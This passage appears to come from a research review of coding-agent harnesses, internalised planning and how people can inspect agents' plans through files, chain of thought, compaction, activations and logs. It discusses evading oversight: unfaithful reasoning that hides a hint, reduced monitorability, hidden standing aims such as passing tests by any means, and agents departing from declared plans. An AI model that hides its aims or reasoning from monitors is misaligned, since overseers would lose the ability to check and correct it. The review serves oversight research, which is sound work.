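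Developers of commercial models have adopted two policies. The first is to train a model in the harness they will sell. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training inside KCoder, a terminal coding agent already in use, because a model trained in a simplified loop adapts to a harness that no customer will run. Such training could explain results like GPT-5.4's large lead on CORE-Bench when run in Codex.

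The other policy is to vary the harness. KAT-Coder's developers use mini-SWE-agent for its simple control flow and add fuller harnesses that compress and rearrange the history, as products do. According to Le and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 also vary the harness during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) claims that its model follows tool formats consistently across five environments. None of these reports compares how much the model gains from an explicit plan before and after the training, which would show whether planning had moved into the model.

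### Scaffolds that developers remove after training

A scaffold can also serve as a training aid that disappears before the model goes into use. In reinforcement learning, a hint can make a hard task informative. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, this is about 8% when p is 0.01 and 99% when p is 0.5. A hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore gives the model something to learn from almost every time.

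Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, used GPT-5.5 to write such hints for much smaller models. The student in their ALFWorld experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 read the student's recent attempts, identified why it was failing at each type of household job and wrote a short strategy. When the student kept placing only one of two objects, for example, the strategy explained how to find and place the second. The system then compared each new strategy with the old one and with no strategy on reserved tasks. Students saw the strategies in at most half of the training groups and never in the final test. The table gives success rates in that test.

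| Version | Success without any scaffold |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Strategies revised every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Strategies revised every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with no strategies | 86.7% |
| Strategies shown in every group | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| No trial on reserved tasks | 79.8% |
| Fixed strategies from an earlier project | 78.6% |

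Showing the strategies every time lowered the score by 7.9 points. Zhang et al. attribute this to the student never practising without help, which the test required. They also call this version slightly worse than training with no strategies, but that is less certain. The 86.7% baseline comes from another paper and is not a simple average over the six types of task, as the AutoScaffold score is. A simple average of that paper's six scores is 84.6%, so the student that always had help may have matched the baseline or slightly beaten it. Untested and fixed strategies were clearly harmful by either measure.

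The students evidently kept their gains without help. On question answering, the improvement was as large on five unfamiliar sets of questions (4.1 points) as on the two sets used in training (3.8). But Zhang and colleagues did not test the finished AutoScaffold students with the strategies restored, so they cannot say whether the strategies would still help. The training log suggests that the answer differs by type of job. At step 40, early in training, the teacher began showing the strategy for cleaning jobs less often because the student already did well on them and gained little from it. Late in training, it showed the strategy for two-object jobs more often because those jobs were still hard.

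*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) did restore and remove scaffolds, and found that advice and tools behave differently. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model on software issues with three forms of written advice, then took the advice away. After training with advice that explained when and why a kind of repair works, the model averaged 38.3% across three versions of SWE-bench, compared with 35.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Hints that named the functions or variables to change raised success during training, but the model averaged 32.7% without them. The hints let the model skip finding the right code, so it got little practice at the hardest part of an unaided repair.

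The same researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol improve the harness during training by adding tools and hooks, which are messages the harness sends automatically when certain events occur. With the advice removed, they compared a model that had trained with these additions and one that had not. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Tested in the plain harness | Tested with the added tools and hooks | Gain |
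|---|---|---|---|
| In the plain harness | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 points |
| With the added tools and hooks | 39.1% | 44.9% | 5.7 points |

Training with the harness additions barely changed what the model could do without them but nearly doubled what it gained from them, which is the opposite of internalisation. As training continued, the model tested its repairs less and less often, despite having a testing tool and reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore changed the tool that prepares the final repair so that it ran the related tests automatically, which moved testing from the model to the harness.

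The researchers trained each version only once, and they warn that larger models may already do much of what the tools do. The pattern is consistent with the result for the small courier model in *AgentSpec*, which gained from richer memories only if it had trained with summaries. Training can therefore make a scaffold more or less valuable, depending on whether the scaffold was present throughout. *Harness-S* (2026), however, finds that some behaviour a model learned in variant harnesses can persist in the original one.

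### Plans that nobody asked for

Some models now plan or persist without being prompted to. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to state a plan before it starts work. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers report that its average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during reinforcement learning, and they describe this as an emerging ability to work over long horizons. Longer runs could also mean more repeated attempts, so run length alone is weak evidence of planning.

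Researchers can look for unwritten plans inside a model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant".

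Qwen-3 models had internal features for "accountant" that were active before the models wrote the article. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an". Amplifying them fivefold in cases where a model had chosen the wrong article made it more likely to choose correctly. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Larger models did more of this kind of planning, but even they seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

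Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from a model's internal state at the end of the first. The signal was stronger in larger models in all three families they tested. They then swapped in the internal state from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The test used only five pairs of prompts.

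These studies provide little evidence on whether agentic training creates planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it compared a small model, Gemma-2-2B, before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions. Both versions planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, so the tuning seems to have refined an existing ability.

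*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, acting as an agent with four possible actions at each step. After the model had written its reasoning, the best classifier predicted the next action 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another classifier, using the state before any reasoning, predicted all of the next five actions 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model weakly encodes its next several actions before it writes anything. But it may not use this information, and five actions are far short of a plan for several hours of programming.

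### Where the plan for a task is kept

A model's weights can hold a tendency to plan and knowledge of how code repairs usually go. They can't hold the agent's plan for repairing a particular file, such as `auth.ts`, because they don't change while it works. That plan has to be either in internal states that the model recomputes from its context or in text that the harness keeps. If a product drops its to-do list and the agent still works coherently, the plan may therefore have moved into the model's private reasoning, which is also text.

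OpenAI's results suggest that its models plan in their private reasoning, since GPT-5 did better at customer service when developers returned its earlier reasoning with each request. But the Qwen3-Coder-30B model tested in *DCAS* does not produce private reasoning, so its 10-point gain without a plan must have come from better choices at each step or from plans it wrote in its ordinary output. Although the training trajectories are public, *DCAS* does not report how often the fine-tuned model wrote a plan unprompted, which would help decide between these explanations.

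The provider's context management can also hold part of the plan. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a model trained on compressed histories has to learn to retrieve information that is no longer in its context, and that the product must then offer the same means of retrieval. Some of what looks like internalised planning may therefore be skill at using one provider's compaction and stored reasoning. That would help explain why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize replaced OpenAI's context features with visible notes.

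A direct test would run one model on the same long tasks under four conditions, with or without an explicit plan and with its earlier reasoning kept or discarded after each step. If the plan helps only when the harness discards the reasoning, the kept reasoning was serving as a plan. If the plan helps in neither case, the model can reconstruct its plan from the record of its actions, which is the strongest form of internalisation. ARC Prize's two harnesses come close to comparing kept with discarded reasoning, but neither adds an explicit plan.

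## What people can inspect when the plan is no longer written down

Anthropic's newest models seem to stay on task without a to-do list, so Claude Code no longer gives them one by default. The list also showed users what the agent intended to do next. Some researchers had hoped that readable plans would make agents safer, so losing them could matter even where success rates don't fall.

### The argument from readable files

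In 2023, two philosophers argued that readable plans make it less likely that people will lose control of advanced AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, had in mind scaffolded agents such as the characters of *Generative Agents*. Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in files that people can read.
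2. The program gives the model these sentences when it has to decide something, so they determine what the agent does.
3. A language model alone cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans.
4. A model with a secret long-term plan would therefore have to store it in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

If all four steps hold, people can learn an agent's goals by reading its files, and they can stop it if its plans look dangerous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible reduction in risk, starting from Carlsmith's estimate that artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, has about a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. This is the product of four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this grows until it permanently disempowers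 humanity (0.4), and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe (0.95). If language agents cut the first and third probabilities tenfold and halve the second, the total falls to about 0.05%. With milder cuts, it falls to 1.9%.

Readable files matter mainly for the third chance, because they let people detect and disable an agent that is seeking power. Restoring that chance to 0.4 while keeping the other reductions gives about 0.5% in the first case and 3.7% in the second. Readability therefore accounts for a factor of ten in the first case and two in the second, and the rest of the reduction comes from giving agents their goals in ordinary language.

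Step 3 fails if coherence comes from the weights, because a model that has learned to carry a long job through doesn't need a planner's files. Step 4 then holds only in part. A plan that depends on events during the job still has to be stored outside the weights, but it may be stored in private reasoning or an encrypted summary. A standing aim doesn't have to be stored outside the weights. For example, a model whose training left it with a tendency to make tests pass by any means would start every session with that tendency, and its notes file would contain no trace of it. Step 2 is also weaker, because a model with strong habits of its own may not follow the files.

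The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that even if the underlying model developed its own goals, it would have no incentive to mislead and would not know which answers would steer the agent, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive one. This premise does not hold for current coding agents, whose developers train the model inside the harness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested that the safest path might be to keep the model at about the level of GPT-4 and improve its memory and tools. Developers have instead improved the models a great deal and removed some of the scaffolds.

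When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked why it did not discuss the security of the underlying model. The argument also covers only loss of control. Kirk-Giannini restated that limit in a later reply to Yum, a critic concerned about people using well-aligned systems to cause harm.

### Four places where a plan can be

An agent without a to-do list may still have a plan. The table compares the places where it could be.

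| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | Does a change affect what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file or task list | Anyone with access to the agent's files or log | The user, the developer or the agent | Often, but agents also depart from it |
| The chain of thought | Whoever runs the model; Codex users get a summary | Whoever runs the model; some developers can only keep it or drop it | Dropping it can lower the score |
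| Compacted history | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with short notes instead of kept reasoning and compaction |
| The model's activations (its internal states as it computes) | Researchers with access to the weights | The same researchers | Sometimes, in small experiments |

The first row is the only one in which an ordinary user can both read the plan and correct it. In the second, a user can sometimes remove the reasoning but cannot rewrite it to fix one mistaken step. For example, Anthropic lets developers clear Claude's earlier thinking from the history before the next request, which can show whether the reasoning mattered.

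### Readable and encrypted summaries

Providers differ most in how they handle compacted history. OpenAI's compaction service returns a shortened history with an encrypted item, as in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, this item is opaque and carries forward the earlier state and reasoning. The example in OpenAI's *Compact conversation* uses GPT-6 Astra, so the method applies to the company's flagship model.

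A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, includes what appears to be a passage from the documentation. According to the passage, the service keeps every user message word for word and replaces the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item.

Keeping the user's messages prevents the worst loss in the invented login project, where a summary left out the remark about a client's 12-hour sessions. But a person who opens the compacted context sees everything the user asked for and nothing the agent did or decided. If the developer saved a separate log of the earlier steps, it shows what happened before compaction but not which parts the model still has. If the agent later repeats a failed repair, a reader can't tell whether the encrypted item left out the failure or the model ignored it.

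Claude's compaction produces a summary in words and, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*, puts it in a separate block, so a reader can check it for a particular instruction. AWS's *Compaction*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on its cloud service, adds that compaction drops every message before that block. Developers can also write the summary in their own program and correct it before the model sees it.

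Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, works with several providers and can use either an ordinary summary or the provider's own compaction, which the institute describes as a provider-specific representation. By default, Inspect warns the model to save important material to its memory before an ordinary summary, but not before the provider's compaction. A tester who chooses the provider's method may therefore lose the readable summary and get fewer notes.

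A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other programs, includes a field for an unencrypted summary that a program can display to the user. The field is optional, so an agent could comply with the proposal without providing a summary.

### Whether agents follow a plan they are given

A written plan is useful to an observer only if the agent's actions bear some relation to it. Thangarajah and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs as evidence that plan quality and how closely the agent follows the plan are the primary drivers of success. That analysis is probably an earlier version of *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the one who tested combinations of components). The current version covers 21,120 runs and supports a weaker conclusion.

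Liu and colleagues ran four models in SWE-agent: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and test the repair. The researchers classified every action by phase and then scored each run from 0 to 1 on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at all. Order is the share of them that first appear in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. The overall score is

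compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits without testing has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63. An agent that goes through all four phases in order but repairs the wrong file has a compliance of 1. Compliance therefore measures whether the agent followed a general routine, not whether it carried out a particular intention.

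Successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed runs for only two of the four models, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be chance. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely, though that could also be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy issues, where the description already identified the fault, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Treating its departures from the plan as warning signs would therefore mostly have flagged easy issues.

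The researchers then changed the plan to test whether it controls the agent. All four models solved fewer issues without it. The drop was large for DeepSeek-R1 but small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still followed much of the same routine unprompted. When the plan put the reproduction test after the edit, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway. The models that needed the plan least were also the most likely to depart from it, so the plan was the least reliable guide to their behavior.

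Small changes to the plan could also have effects unrelated to its content. DeepSeek-R1 issued malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 issues after the researchers removed the reproduction phase, and on 413 when they instead added a request for a summary of the changes at the end. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success of all four models, whereas Anthropic's engineers said similar reminders made later models stick to an outdated list. The difference may be because none of the four models in the study is near the current frontier.

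### Whether agents follow a plan they wrote themselves

The plan in that study came from the harness. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to choose a way of planning and write their own plan for each task. An ordinary ReAct loop then received the plan as text. A run counted as following the plan if every step the researchers could check appeared in the declared order, even if other actions came in between.

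Oota and colleagues compared this with a loop that had no plan and with programs that enforce one, for example by handing each part of the plan to a separate worker. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows the best of four methods that enforce a plan.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that kept to the plan | Success, no plan | Success, plan as text | Success, best enforced plan |
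|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 21.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 26B | 12.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 |

Agents followed their own plans in roughly a quarter of these runs or fewer. The rates were higher on two sets of web-browsing tasks, at 28% to 45% and 42% to 68%. In the table, adding the plan as text changed success rates by −2.4 to +4.4 points. These plans therefore didn't describe the agents' behaviour well or improve it much.

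The criterion is strict, though, and longer plans are more likely to fail it. An agent with an independent 80% chance of keeping each step would keep all of a five-step plan 33% of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11% of the time. This explains some of the steep decline that Oota and colleagues report for longer plans. It is also hard to say what counts as following a plan. Two people who judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs reached an agreement of only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. Two overseers who relied on such judgements would often disagree about whether an agent had done what it declared.

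Enforced plans are a better record, because the harness decides which step comes next and logs it. They also raised success, though the last column exaggerates the effect because it shows the best of four methods. On ALFWorld, the best method for two of the models tries several plans and keeps the most promising result. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose its own method, enforcement raised its success rate to 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

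A plan that looks sensible is also weak evidence that the agent will succeed. On ALFWorld, the correlation between a judge model's plan-quality scores and success on individual tasks never exceeded 0.181. These correlations do not show whether a reviewer could recognise a harmful plan, which may be easier than predicting success.

### Reading the chain of thought

If the to-do list has moved into private reasoning, people can try to inspect it by reading that reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. On a hard enough task, a model has to write down intermediate steps because the text is its working memory, so its plan should appear there. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning but don't have to, so a monitor has less reason to rely on it.

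Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. Heavier training on outcomes could make the reasoning less readable, training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it misleading, and future models might reason without text. They ask developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release a model.

A model's written reasoning does not always include what influenced its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 justified answers that a biased prompt had suggested, without mentioning the bias. The two philosophers could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and were not much worried by it. But Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found something similar in models trained to reason at length. When Claude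 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time. The result fits the distinction that Korbak and colleagues draw, because the model could use the hint without writing about it. It is less informative about long tasks, where the model needs to write more down.

In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), monitors that saw the chain of thought generally did better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore gain some oversight by running a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this would take more compute for the same ability.

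In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. This is only one model, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because users don't receive Astra's full reasoning. Still, Korbak and colleagues warned about this kind of change. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that Astra may keep much of its plan in its private reasoning. If so, the reasoning an overseer would most want to read has become harder to monitor.

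### Reading the model's activations

Activations would be useful to inspect if models stopped writing down their plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected that better methods for probing a model's inner beliefs would make deception harder. Experiments so far are far from achieving this. For example, the classifiers trained on GPT-OSS-20B would be useless as an alarm, because more than nine in ten of their predictions of the model's next five actions contained a mistake.

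Classifiers of this kind also need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. Researchers can label the next action or the rhyme at the end of a line, but not an aim that nobody has thought of. Experiments that alter the activations, such as the one that made a Qwen model choose "an" instead of "a", give stronger evidence that a representation is part of a plan, but they concern choices a few words ahead. Only the company that holds a proprietary model's weights can use either method on it.

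### Reconstructing a run from its log

Defenders of simpler harnesses reply that people don't need a plan as long as the harness logs the agent's actions. A log also records what the agent did rather than what it said it would do, but someone has to make sense of it.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns an agent's log into an explanation for ordinary users. The program splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the log contains evidence for it, either in the agent's text or in tool results. If the agent acts as though it has established a date that appears nowhere in the log, the program labels that requirement "ungrounded". A language model does part of this work, but fixed rules check that each claim refers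 to an actual entry in the log. Another call to the model then writes the explanation from the checked report.

Vineis and colleagues tested this on 548 logs from agents that answered questions with tools. For 32 of the logs, a person reconstructed the steps by hand. The program's reports matched 81.6% of the person's entries, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the same form without the checks. This comparison favors the program, because any small discrepancy counted as an error and the researchers designed the form themselves. The ratings of plain-language explanations are more informative. People judged 46% of 26 explanations unfaithful to what had happened when the model wrote them directly from the log, but none of the 32 written from the checked reports.

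The explanations came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model, so a stronger model might explain logs better without help. A second language model rated 83% of the direct explanations good overall, while people rated only 22% of them good, so an automatic check can pass fluent explanations of an agent's behaviour that are wrong.

Logs without a written plan did not seem harder to explain. The reports matched 90.4% of the person's entries for a plain ReAct agent, 84.2% for an agent with an explicit planning step, and 64.4% for a third agent whose logs contained mostly its reasoning and no explicit tool calls. These differences are uncertain because there were only 8 to 12 logs per agent, but they are consistent with the view that an observer depends more on a complete record of actions and results than on a written plan, at least for questions that take a few dozen steps.

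The method can explain only what the harness recorded. It cannot use encrypted reasoning, and it infers what the agent had decided from what the agent did next. It also works after the agent has acted. People can find out from a log that an agent changed the wrong file, but with a plan they could have objected before the change.

### Whether a simple loop is easier to check

Another reply is that a plain loop leaves less to read, because the record contains only one model's sequence of actions. A harness such as Triframe also records proposals and ratings for actions the agent never took.

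A plain loop does not always leave a shorter record than an agent with a planner, however. In Starace's experiment, the ReAct agents made more than twice as many tool calls per question as the agents with a planner, although the two groups had different tools. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, some logs, together with the instructions, exceeded 250,000 tokens, which was too long for the model that was supposed to explain them and would be no easier for a person to read. The model failed to produce a direct explanation for 99 of the 548 logs after 20 attempts each.

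A scaffold's plan can also mislead the agent, the reader or both. Each of the four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, solved some issues only when Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan. In those cases, the plan had required a reproduction test, and the agent wrote an incorrect one and kept changing its repair to pass it. After the researchers allowed for chance, there were only 4 to 16 such issues per model. A stale list misleads the reader more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes in YC-Bench showed a healthy bank balance when the company was already in debt.

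### Keeping a list for the people watching

Developers can keep a written list for observers even if the model works equally well without one, as Anthropic suggests for its newest models.

The number of extra tokens the model reads depends mostly on how the agent updates the list. In an example with invented numbers, an agent takes 100 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens, so the model reads 10 million tokens in all. The agent rewrites a 200-token list ten times at regular intervals. Each version stays in the context for about 50 more steps, which adds 100,000 tokens of reading, or 1%. If every update also takes a step of its own, the model reads the whole context ten more times, which adds another million tokens, or 10%. The agent can avoid most of this extra reading by updating the list in the same step as another tool call. The harm to quality is harder to estimate, because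 a list can still hold an agent to a plan it should drop.

A written plan is weaker evidence of what an agent will do if the agent doesn't depend on it. If the agent would do the same work without the plan, the plan only reports its intentions, and can do so carelessly or wrongly. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this problem gets worse as models internalise a routine, since the models with the strongest habits were the ones that ignored changes to the written plan.

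The list remains useful as a commitment that people can check. In the `auth.ts` example, one line of the agent's plan was to leave the tests alone. A short program can compare that line with the files the agent changed and alert someone if the test file is among them. This check works whether or not the plan guided the agent. Developers who care about this rule can also have the harness block edits to the test file, which protects it without anyone reading the plan.
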